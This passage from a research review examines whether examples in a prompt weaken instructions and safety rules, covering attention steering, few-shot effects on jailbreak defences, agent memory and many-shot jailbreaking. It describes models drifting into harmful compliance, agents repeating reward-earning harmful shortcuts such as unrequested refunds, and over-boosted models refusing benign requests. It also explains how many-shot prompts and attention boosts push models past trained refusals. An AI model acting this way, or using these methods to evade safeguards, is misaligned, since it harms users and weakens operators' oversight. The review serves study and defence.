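
Blanks contain no information about the task, so this is the best evidence in the older work that dilution alone can do harm. But blanks also push the demonstrations apart and make the prompt look odd, and the experiment concerned attention to the query rather than to an instruction.

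Yuan and colleagues' remedy, FocusICL, masks the parts of the demonstrations that get the least attention and splits the rest into batches, each placed next to the query. It raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.8 points for LongChat, 3.1 for Vicuna-7B and 2.0 for Llama-3-8B. The batches also keep most demonstrations from attending to one another, so the gain may not come only from more attention to the query. Without FocusICL, the model's late internal states shifted steadily as demonstrations were added, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to the loss of attention. The Bayesian account would also predict a shift, since more examples provide more evidence about the task.

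The standard early measurement for system prompts comes from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". Over eight rounds, the copy under test followed its system prompt less and less. It also began to follow the other copy's system prompt, which it could only pick up from that copy's messages.

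To look for a cause of the drift, Li and colleagues tracked one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The share of attention weight on the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed nearly constant within a turn. Uniform dilution would instead produce a smooth decline with every token, whoever wrote it. They suggest that the model's internal representation of its own text stays close to that of the system prompt, while the other speaker's text introduces new directions. They describe falling attention and drifting behaviour as co-occurring, which is right because they tracked only one head, in a different model from the one whose behaviour drifted.

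Newer work measures how much of the prompt survives inside the model, not how much attention it gets. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, then compared the internal states at each later position. Any difference must come from the prompts. After $t$ tokens it shrank roughly as

$$\text{difference} \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

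In trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At $\alpha = 0.6$, making the text ten times as long reduces the difference to a quarter. If every token got equal attention, a prompt's share of the weight would shrink with $\alpha = 1$, so the difference fades more slowly than equal attention would suggest.

Xiang calls attention weights a misleading proxy for what remains of the prompt. Part of the reason is that a prompt can also act through relay, in which later tokens absorb information about the prompt and the model attends to those tokens. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, training weakened relay, starting before attention sinks formed.

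The tests used ordinary prose that contained no examples and didn't contradict the prompt, so some fading happens without any conflict. They covered at most about 2,000 tokens in fairly small models, and they measured only the prompt's trace inside the model. An instruction to write in French can also continue to have an effect through the French text the model has already produced, but the experiment excludes that effect by holding the text fixed.

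A fall in attention doesn't reliably predict a fall in performance either. In three small models, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found that the average attention weight on a token 80 positions back was 82 to 92% lower than on one 5 positions back. But the rate of this decline didn't predict how well a model could retrieve one of four made-up facts. The model's general capacity predicted this better. The comparison included too few models to rule out a moderate relationship between the rate of decline and retrieval.

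### Three parts of an example's effect

Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, split the effect of examples on a head into three terms. Let $z_0$ be the head's output without examples and $z_1$ its output with them. Let $r_E$ be the average of the examples' value vectors, weighted by attention, and let $z'$ be what the head would output from the original text alone after the examples have changed its scores and vectors. Then

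$$z_1 - z_0 = \underbrace{\lambda r_E}_{\text{retrieval}} - \underbrace{\lambda z_0}_{\text{redistribution}} + \underbrace{(1 - \lambda)(z' - z_0)}_{\text{context change}}$$

Retrieval is what the head copies from the examples. Redistribution is what the original text loses because attention weight shifts to the examples. Context change is the effect of the examples on how the model processes everything else. Woo and colleagues apply this decomposition to a prompt with a query and no separate instruction, but the algebra is the same if the original text includes an instruction.

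For example, suppose each output is a single number measuring how strongly it pushes towards obeying the instruction. Let $z_0 = 1$, $z' = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, and suppose the examples push the other way, with $r_E = -0.5$. Retrieval then contributes −0.30, redistribution −0.60 and context change −0.08, so the push falls from 1 to 0.02, mostly through redistribution. If the examples instead agree with the instruction, with $r_E = 1$, retrieval contributes +0.60 and cancels redistribution. The instruction loses 60% of its attention weight in both cases, but in the second the push falls only to 0.92.

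Attention dilution is the claim that the redistribution term causes the failure. A measured fall in attention to the instruction can't establish this, because $\lambda$ also multiplies the retrieval term. Even measuring all three terms in every head wouldn't fully establish it, since redistribution in an early layer can appear as context change in a later one.

Woo and colleagues compared runs with and without examples, then fitted a correction to each attention layer that reproduces the total change, without measuring the terms separately. On 12 classification tasks, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 73.5% without examples, 78.6% with them, and 80.7% with the correction and no examples in the prompt. A version that added the same fixed vector to every query scored only 72.8%, so the effect of the examples depends heavily on the query. A model can evidently behave as if it had examples when no example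 tokens take up its attention. But the correction imitates the redistribution term along with the other two, so this result isn't evidence against dilution.

### Raising attention to chosen text

A causal test has to change the attention weights without changing the prompt. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial* by varying how strongly a 13-billion-parameter model attended to each of four film-review examples. This changed its accuracy by up to 40 points, and the best setting beat the unmodified model by 15 points. The distribution of attention can therefore greatly affect the answer, although this test shifted attention among examples, not between examples and an instruction.

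Two methods published in 2025 target instructions. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstABoost, which adds a constant $B$ to the score of every instruction token, in all heads and layers. This multiplies each token's term in the softmax by $e^B$. In the worked example with 800 tokens at a score of 0, a bias of 1.85 raises the instruction's share of the attention weight from 28% back to its original 71%. But it also cuts the query's share, which had already fallen from 29% to 11% when the examples were added, to less than 5%.

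The other method, SpotLight, comes from Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*. It sets a target share $\psi_{\text{target}}$, usually 10%, and intervenes only when the instruction's current share $\psi$ is lower, by adding

$$B = \log \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi}$$

An instruction with 2% of the weight gets a fivefold boost, which brings it to 9.3%. In the worked example, SpotLight would do nothing, because the instruction's 28% share is already above the target.

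Guardieiro and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to compare both methods with an older one, PASTA, which reduces selected heads' attention to everything except the instruction. The table shows average success by task type.

| Task type | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt an AI persona | 86.0% | 88.5% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Express an emotion | 69.3% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
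| Jailbreaking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |
| Question answering | 62.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoid toxicity | 64.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

More attention helped a lot with emotions and somewhat with personas, but it didn't help with question answering or toxicity. Guardieiro and colleagues write that InstABoost never harms performance. The small drop on toxicity is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't contradict their claim.

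Venkateswaran and Contractor tested their method, SpotLight, on seven models with 3 to 72 billion weights. On a standard benchmark, the share of prompts in which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points. In five-turn conversations, SpotLight reduced the average loss of accuracy from 18.2% to 9.3%. Of the steering results, this one best fits dilution, because SpotLight made more difference as text accumulated.

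### Side effects

A boost that is too strong makes the model neglect the question. When Guardieiro and colleagues raised SpotLight's target to 40% and asked for a definition of art in a sad tone, the model expressed sadness and never mentioned art. InstABoost's responses lost relevance more slowly. Judging from the worked example, the model may neglect the question because little weight remains for it once the instruction has most of the weight.

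The same problem affects refusals. Venkateswaran and Contractor emphasised system prompts that told models to refuse harmful requests and answer benign ones. At the usual 10% target, models refused more harmful requests and on average answered slightly more benign ones. At higher targets, they refused more of both. PASTA made two of the models refuse every benign request in the test.

These methods also strengthen whatever text someone marks as the instruction. On the jailbreaking tasks in the table, InstABoost raised the share of attempts that got past the model's trained refusals from 0 to 59%. Extra attention is therefore a safeguard only if the operator controls which text gets it. Steering also requires access to the model's internals and slows responses. SpotLight increased Llama 3.1 8B's average response time on one benchmark from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds.

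### Why a successful boost doesn't identify the cause

If boosting attention to an instruction makes a model obey it, that doesn't prove that a loss of attention caused the disobedience. Suppose an instruction has lost no attention and contributes 3 nats towards obeying, while the examples contribute 4 nats against it. The model disobeys. If a boost in attention raises the instruction's contribution to 4.5 nats, the instruction outweighs the examples and the model obeys.

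Published results show that boosting attention to instructions helps even when the prompt has no examples to draw attention away from them. Most of Guardieiro and colleagues' prompts had a short instruction followed directly by a query. Venkateswaran and Contractor also tested prompts without demonstrations and left few-shot prompts to future work.

Marking text also gives the model information. In one of Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests, each question came with ten paragraphs, only two of which contained the relevant facts. Emphasising those facts raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of exactly correct answers from 54% to 59%. The emphasis showed where the relevant facts were, which the model would otherwise have had to work out. Marking an instruction likewise shows which part of the prompt is the instruction.

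Xiang tested this more directly by comparing two attention boosts with the same average strength. One grew with the length of the text to compensate for the dilution, and the other stayed constant. If growing dilution caused the failures, the growing boost should have worked better, but in conversations of several turns it improved instruction-following no more than the constant one. Xiang concludes that the benefit comes from the extra attention itself, not from matching the boost to the loss. The growing boost also made models repeat the instruction in their answers. Its effect in conversations was only a trend, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage over the constant boost.

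Raising attention to a word doesn't necessarily improve a model's performance either. When Dangal and Shakya raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-weight Llama model did no better, and a larger Llama model may have done slightly worse. They conclude that average attention describes a model's behavior but doesn't control it. Their test is too narrow to support that conclusion, because function words carry far less information about the task than an instruction does. They also confirmed the rise in attention only at short distances, while their null results include longer ones.

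### Dilution or a different task?

The main alternative to dilution is the Bayesian account, in which examples change which task the model infers. In the decomposition, the Bayesian account corresponds to retrieval and context change, while dilution corresponds to redistribution.

Dilution can at most make a model behave as if an instruction were absent, a limit the rival account doesn't have. In Camassa and Shiller's trials, a model that had only lost track of the instruction to answer "USA" would have given the atomic number of carbon. Models instead answered "EU", which they could get only from the scripted replies. Lost attention may have made this easier, but it can't explain the answer by itself. Nor can it fully explain why the chatbot began to follow its partner's system prompt.

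Comparisons at a fixed length also support the rival account over dilution. Sinha and colleagues kept the number of turns constant and found that wrong earlier answers did more harm than correct ones. Dilution could explain this only if wrong answers drew more attention than correct ones, which nobody has measured.

Dilution is a more plausible explanation when the model would break the rule by default. If the instruction "Never repeat a reviewer's name" loses its influence, a model may repeat names simply because they appear in the reviews, even if no example does so. Xiang's results on fading traces and Yuan and colleagues' results on blank spaces both suggest that text can weaken the influence of what comes before or after it without contradicting it, though neither experiment tested whether a model obeyed a rule.

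The two accounts also overlap. A model gets its evidence about the task partly through attention, so when examples draw weight away from an instruction, they also gain influence as evidence. In Yang and colleagues' result, for instance, changing the weights on four examples changed which of them counted most as evidence. For now, dilution seems a plausible contributor to many failures, but a poor explanation on its own when the model adopts the examples' pattern.

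### An experiment that could separate them

A decisive test would use a rule, a set of examples that break it, and an open model whose attention weights researchers can change. First they would record how much weight each attention head gives the rule with and without the examples in the prompt. Then they would make three changes and measure how often the model follows the rule after each one.

| Change | If dilution is the cause | If the inferred task is the cause |
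|---|---|---|
| Replace the examples with neutral text that draws the same weight | The model still loses the rule | The model follows the rule |
| Remove the examples, but lower the rule's weight to its level with them | The model loses the rule | The model follows the rule |
| Keep the examples, but hold the rule's weight at its level without them | The model follows the rule | The model follows the examples |

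The second change is the most informative, because it produces the supposed cause, lower attention to the instructions, without any examples to imitate. In the worked example, a bias of −1.85 on the instruction tokens would lower their share of attention from 71% to 28%. Existing steering studies have tested something close to the third change, but they usually raise attention well above its original level, which could override the examples' influence whatever caused the failure.

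Keeping the rule's attention weight constant requires taking weight from other text. Taking it from the examples also weakens the evidence they provide, and taking it from the query may cause the model to misread the question. The attention sink is the best source, but shrinking it can disturb the model in other ways, so the researchers would need to check that ordinary answers stay the same.

The test should also include rules that the model would break by default and rules that it would break only by copying the examples. Dilution could explain failures on the first kind but not the second, and averaging the results would hide that difference.

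## Can ordinary examples weaken a safety instruction by accident?

Operators rarely write examples that break their own safety rules. More often, a prompt contains a safety instruction followed by a few examples about something else, or by a record of routine tasks the model has already done. These don't contradict the instruction, but they might still weaken it by drawing the model's attention away from it or by setting a pattern of complying with requests. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether this happens.

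### Three examples after a safety prompt

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compared two short safety prompts. The role prompt tells the model it is a safe and harmless assistant that refuses harmful requests. The task prompt tells it that its task is to give safe answers and it must refuse harmful requests. They followed each prompt with either three harmless questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, or three harmful requests and refusals.

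The models then received 520 harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench, each combined with six published jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's refusals). Another language model judged whether the responses were safe. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

| Model | No safety prompt | Role prompt | Role, harmless examples | Role, refusing examples | Task prompt | Task, harmless examples | Task, refusing examples |
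|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Three harmless examples after the task prompt cut Qwen-7B-Chat's rate from 96.5% to 75.3%, but raised Qwen3-8B's from 93.1% to 97.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. They report that harmless examples raised the rate by an average of 2.0 points with the role prompt and lowered it by 6.6 points with the task prompt. For refusing examples, the average changes were +2.2 and −8.7 points.

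These averages cover different sets of models. The task prompt's averages include all five models, but the role prompt's leave out the reasoning model, which lost 5.0 and 13.2 points. With all five models included, the role prompt's averages are +0.1 and −0.9. Without the reasoning model, harmless examples improved the role prompt by an average of 1.4 points, not the published 2.0, which matches the average of the three models that improved. The task prompt's average change of −6.6 points also depends heavily on one model from 2023, Qwen-7B-Chat, and shrinks to −3.0 without it.

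The average changes over four benchmarks are smaller still. Harmless examples lowered the rate by 0.6 points with the role prompt and 3.0 with the task prompt, and refusing examples lowered it by 0.9 and 4.0. The standard deviations range from 3.1 to 7.6 points, so the effect varied far more between models and benchmarks than the averages suggest. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, examples after the task prompt lowered Qwen-7B-Chat's rate by 14.2 points and raised Qwen3-8B's by 8.4.

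The results therefore support the claim that a few harmless examples can sharply reduce safety in some small models under attack, but they provide little evidence that role prompts benefit from examples or that task prompts always suffer. Wang and colleagues also used only one wording of each safety prompt. Since small changes in format can shift these models' accuracy by many points, another wording might have given a different ranking.

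### Was attention the cause?

Wang and colleagues attribute the task prompt's losses to attention dilution, using the softmax argument from the previous section, but they never measured attention. They call the proposed mechanisms hypotheses in their list of limitations, although in one table they present a rise in attention entropy (how evenly attention is spread) as an observation.

The argument also doesn't explain why examples would affect the two prompts differently. The role prompt has 22 words and the task prompt 26, both include an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and both come before the examples, so added text should take attention from either one. Wang and colleagues say the role prompt benefits from its early position while examples push the task prompt towards the middle, but they also describe a set-up in which the system prompt always comes first.

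They also argue that refusing examples, being longer, weakened the task prompt more than harmless ones did. The paper prints one example of each kind, and the refusing one is slightly shorter. For Llama-2 and Qwen-7B-Chat, harmless examples weakened the prompt more, which would be unexpected if length were the main cause.

Two figures in the table are more direct evidence that dilution isn't the full explanation. With the task prompt and harmless examples, Qwen-7B-Chat gave safe responses in 75.3% of trials, compared with 79.0% without any safety prompt. For Llama-2, the rate was 83.0%, compared with 86.5%. Dilution alone shouldn't make the rate lower than it was with no safety instruction. The examples may also have weakened the models' trained refusals.

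Wang and colleagues didn't test the same examples without a safety prompt, so their experiment can't show whether the examples weakened the safety instruction or the model's trained refusal.

### Agents that become safer after routine work

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that completing ordinary tasks first made models safer. They built 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account and a hospital portal, each with three to eight software tools for an agent to use. The agent completed between zero and 20 routine tasks, such as checking a balance or listing files, before receiving one of 400 harmful requests, such as making a fraudulent transfer. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent took or intended to take a harmful action.

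All seven models became safer, by 9 to 52 points, after 20 completed tasks. Each completed task is an unplanned demonstration of doing what the user asks, so one might have expected 20 of them to make the agent more compliant with the harmful request as well.

The system prompt in the main experiment contained no safety instruction, so the result concerns refusal learned in training. Sun and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a system prompt that told the model to put user safety first and refuse harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of safe outcomes when the harmful request came first and when it came after 20 routine tasks.

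| Model | No rule, first | No rule, after 20 tasks | Rule, first | Rule, after 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 57.8 | 14.8 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 67.4 | 78.6 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8 | 75.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9 | 91.8 | 89.6 | 94.8 |

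With the safety instruction in place, examples of routine tasks didn't make any model less safe. They still made six models safer, by 5 to 73 points, and left Qwen3.5-9B unchanged.

A rise in safety doesn't prove that the rule kept its influence, because the models also became safer without it. To measure reliance on the rule, one can compare outcomes with and without it at the same point in the conversation. If $s_0$ is the percentage of safe outcomes without the rule and $s_1$ the percentage with it, the rule prevents this share of the unsafe outcomes:

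$$\frac{s_1 - s_0}{100 - s_0}$$

For Llama-3.3-70B, the share rose from (60.6 − 23.6)/76.4, or 48%, at the start to 68% after 20 tasks. It also rose in Llama-3.1-8B (from 10% to 70%), Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 4B. It fell slightly in Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 26B, and from 54% to 35% in Qwen3.5-9B, where the rule may have lost some influence while the routine tasks made up for it. Across the seven models, the rule shows no consistent loss of influence.

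This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any added text weakens a safety instruction. Twenty tasks with their tool calls add far more text than three short questions, and the instruction stays at the start of the prompt. Sun and colleagues didn't measure attention to the instruction either, so it may have fallen, but if it did, that didn't make the agents less safe.

The effect also appeared on existing benchmarks. Twenty routine tasks raised safety by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm, which contains openly harmful requests, and by 8 points on Agent Safety Bench, where the harm is often less obvious.

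### Which part of the history matters?

To find the source of the gain, Sun and colleagues changed parts of the history. In some versions, they kept the routine requests but replaced the agent's responses with an agreeable sentence, random text or nothing. In others, they kept the responses and changed the requests. The table shows the change in safety after 20 tasks, in points, averaged over the seven models.

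| Requests | Real responses | Agreeable sentence | Random text | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | +25 | +34 | +37 | +24 |
| Random text | +16 | | +15 | |
| Empty | +15 | | | +7 |

The requests mattered more than the responses. Compared with an empty history, real requests alone added 17 points and real responses alone added 8. Sun and colleagues suggest that routine requests activate a more cautious "agent persona", though no experiment tests that explanation.

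For two models, the paper's own figures contradict its claim that any earlier context makes a model safer. Empty turns lowered the safety rate of Qwen3-4B by 8 points and that of Qwen3-30B by 10, while random text on both sides lowered them by 6 and 3 points.

For Llama-3.1-8B, part of the problem may be the first turn. A single routine task raised its rate from 5.7% to 38.8%, and a single exchange of random text raised it to 39.0%. Perhaps this model tends to call a tool in its first response whatever the request is, in which case any earlier exchange could remove the tendency.

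The larger gains from fake responses need a separate check, because an agent that has become worse at using its tools can also do less harm with them. After 20 agreeable sentences, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 79% to 50%. The seven models lost an average of 13 points. Sun and colleagues say accuracy falls because the history teaches the model to answer in plain text instead of calling a tool.

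Llama-3.1-8B probably appeared safer partly because it became less competent, but that explanation doesn't fit every model. Agreeable sentences raised Llama-3.3-70B's safety by 61 points, compared with 38 for its own responses, and lowered its API-Bank score by only 2 points. With agreeable sentences, Qwen3-4B lost 18 points on API-Bank and became no safer than it did with its own responses. The judge also counted harmful intentions, so an agent that agreed to help but never called a tool could still be rated unsafe.

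This objection doesn't apply to the main result, because the agents' average accuracy on routine tasks hardly changed on either API-Bank or a harder multi-turn test.

Sun and colleagues also looked at the models' internal states as they began to respond to the harmful request. A straight boundary separated states that led to safe outcomes from those that led to unsafe ones with over 90% accuracy, and more states fell on the safe side after more tasks. They present this as mechanistic evidence, but if a boundary separates the outcomes well and more outcomes are safe, more states must lie on the safe side. Patching a state from the end of a long history into a short one would test whether that state causes the refusal.

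### Refusing examples can backfire

Examples of refusals, which an operator might add for safety, can weaken a safety instruction even though they show exactly the behaviour it demands. In the AdvBench tests, they lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 93.1% to 82.4% with the task prompt. With reasoning, the model's rate fell by about 13 points with the role prompt and 16 with the task prompt.

Sun and colleagues saw a similar failure in agents. When they filled the history with harmful requests and short refusals, safety rose to between 90 and 99% on their own benchmark. But on AgentHarm, safety fell from 63% to 22% for Qwen3-30B and from 74% to 64% for Gemma 4 4B. The two studies used different requests, so the failures may have different causes. Neither attention dilution nor the Bayesian account obviously predicts them. Examples of refusal should be evidence for refusing, yet they hurt Qwen3-30B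 on one benchmark but not on another.

They also reduced performance on legitimate work. After 20 refusals, the two Llama models refused 13 to 15% of routine tasks, up from almost none, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on API-Bank fell by 20 points.

### Why the studies may disagree

Wang and colleagues disguised every harmful request with a known attack, while Sun and colleagues made the requests plainly. An openly fraudulent transfer may stand out after a history of routine banking tasks, but an attack is designed to hide that contrast. The examples also differed in relevance, since the geography questions had little to do with the requests that followed, while the routine banking tasks used the same tools and setting as the harmful requests.

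The two studies have very few models in common, and all the models in both have downloadable weights. Qwen3-8B improved when harmless examples followed either safety prompt, so the two sets of results partly agree on the newer models. Testing each kind of history with each kind of request in the same models could show which difference matters. For now, operators should test for a loss of safety from harmless examples. Neither study gives a rate that applies to other products.

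Neither study covers a more likely accident, in which ordinary-looking examples break the operator's own rule. A prompt might say "Never repeat a reviewer's name" but include an old customer-service reply that begins "Thank you, Maria". The closest evidence still comes from Camassa and Shiller's trials, where example replies that contradicted a harmless instruction often overrode it.

### Small losses in ordinary quality

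Examples can also make a model slightly worse at following instructions in general. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) studied a prompt designed for base models, with a set of rules and three polished examples. The prompt raised the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2's first-turn score from 6.5 to 7.0 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

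The instruction-trained version of the same model did worse with the prompt. Its average score was 7.55 with an empty prompt, 7.48 with the rules alone, and 7.21 with the rules and all three examples. Most of the drop came in the second turn, where the score fell from 7.18 to 6.48. Each example was a single exchange, so the examples may have taught the model a style that suits a first answer better than a follow-up.

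Zhao and colleagues tested only one instruction-trained model, and MT-Bench doesn't measure safety. But their result is a reason to question whether good examples are always harmless. A model that already follows instructions has less to gain from demonstrations and may still copy their limitations.

The model's first-turn score dropped much more, from 7.92 to 4.29, when the prompt contained example questions without answers. The model sometimes treated the examples as part of the request and tried to answer all of the questions instead of only the user's.

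### Agents that learn from their own records

Many agents store completed tasks and later retrieve the most similar ones as demonstrations. These examples may enter the prompt without anyone checking them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this practice with one agent that answered questions about medical records, one that planned driving routes and one that identified network attacks. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the agents' success rates under different policies for storing completed tasks.

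| Records kept | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every completed task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that an automatic check approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything led to worse performance than adding nothing, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Retrieving a record therefore helps if the record is correct, but if it is faulty, the agent tends to repeat the error and may then store the faulty result as another example.

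Summarising an agent's records doesn't necessarily stop it from repeating mistakes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can derive a faulty rule from its records, act on the rule, and derive it again from the results. A breach of a safety instruction could persist in the same way. If an agent once reveals a customer's name and nobody removes the record, the record becomes an example of revealing names. This is an inference, because Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy, not obedience to rules.

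Keeping only successful records helps if success is defined correctly. *TAME* (2026) argues that routine tasks can leave behind shortcuts that earn high rewards but are unsafe or unreliable, and that selecting records by reward can make these shortcuts more common in memory. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) also concludes from earlier work that neither relevance nor past success guarantees that a memory is useful for the current task.

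*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that offers a refund to a customer who never asked for one, because refunds earned good ratings in its records. The researchers wrote 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with past actions, feedback and a new query. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had scored well in the past but harmed the interests of the user or the business.

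The researchers designed these histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so 60% isn't an estimate of how often real agents go wrong. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, past refunds don't authorise a new one. The models may have treated the ratings as evidence of what the business wanted, which is reasonable until the shortcut conflicts with the business's interests.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve software problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its own work, with nothing planted in its memory. They then put these strategies in the prompt and asked the agent to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

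This is the most worrying result in the group because the strategies came from legitimate work and the model was large. However, it concerns trained refusal rather than a safety instruction, and distilled strategies resemble advice more than demonstrations. Shao and colleagues compared the agent with and without the strategies, but not with neutral text of the same length, so the cause could be the advice or just a prompt full of coding material. The contrast with Sun and colleagues' safer agents suggests that what an agent carries over from routine work matters more than whether it has done such work.

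*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested the memory's influence by removing it from the prompt, and unsafe answers became much less common. The researchers had built the memory to represent one that had already gone wrong, so the test confirms its influence but can't show how often ordinary use produces such a memory.

### Grok and the earlier posts in a thread

A related kind of imitation was involved in July 2025, when Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Hitler and made antisemitic claims, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that an update had accidentally added outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI also said that the underlying language model was not at fault, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic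 Posts* (2025).

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced a more detailed account from xAI, which had run experiments to find the lines responsible. One was an instruction to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply. According to xAI, this made Grok prioritize earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly or refusing. Another was an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

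The earlier posts worked somewhat like demonstrations, since they showed Grok a tone to adopt, and xAI had not chosen them. But the prompt told Grok to imitate them, so Grok was following the operator's instruction when it relied heavily on the thread. The posts didn't defeat an instruction by their number or by drawing attention away from it. Anyone who posted in the thread could supply the text to imitate. The account comes from the company responsible and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

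## Can an attacker use examples to override safety behaviour?

An attacker can choose examples that an operator would never include. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds a new harmful request. This worked on the leading models of 2023. In its plain form, the attack has little effect on some recent models but still affects others.

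Nearly all the evidence concerns trained refusals. The studies measure how often a model refuses a harmful request, and they rarely test whether examples can override a written safety instruction.

### The power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On requests in areas such as deception and violent content, five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently produced harmful responses. The rate of harmful responses was still rising in the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models adopt the harmful answers.

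A success rate reveals little while successes are rare, so the researchers also measured the probability that a model gave to a particular harmful response. The average negative logarithm of this probability, called the loss, followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$C$ sets the overall level of the loss, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as examples accumulate, and $K$ is its floor. As a made-up example, let $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, so the loss is 4 divided by the square root of $n$.

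| Examples | Loss | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% |

The first 60 additional examples raise the probability by 47 points, and the next 192 raise it by only 17. With a floor of $K = 0.5$, no number of examples could take it above 61%. These probabilities make sense for a one-word answer, but the loss of a long response adds up over all its tokens, so any exact response is very improbable even if the model would readily comply with different wording.

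Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on six sets of harmless questions, including TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions. They suggest that the attack works through the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. Two simplified models of induction heads also produced power laws, but the researchers didn't test whether either describes a real language model. Quite different processes can follow similar curves, so these results are only modest evidence for a shared mechanism. If the mechanism is shared, developers may struggle to remove the weakness without making models worse at learning from examples.

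Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, with a higher $\alpha$, so they needed fewer of them. Safety training, whether by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, made a harmful response less likely when the prompt had no examples, but it didn't lower $\alpha$. In the formula, the training raised $C$. If it doubles $C$ from 4 to 8 in the illustration, an attacker needs four times as many examples, 256 instead of 64, to bring the loss down to 0.5. That may be more than the prompt can hold, but a larger $C$ alone doesn't protect a model at every prompt length.

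These results come from models that are now about three years old. The basic form of the attack also required a developer interface, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert replies attributed to the model.

### Three hypotheses about mixed examples

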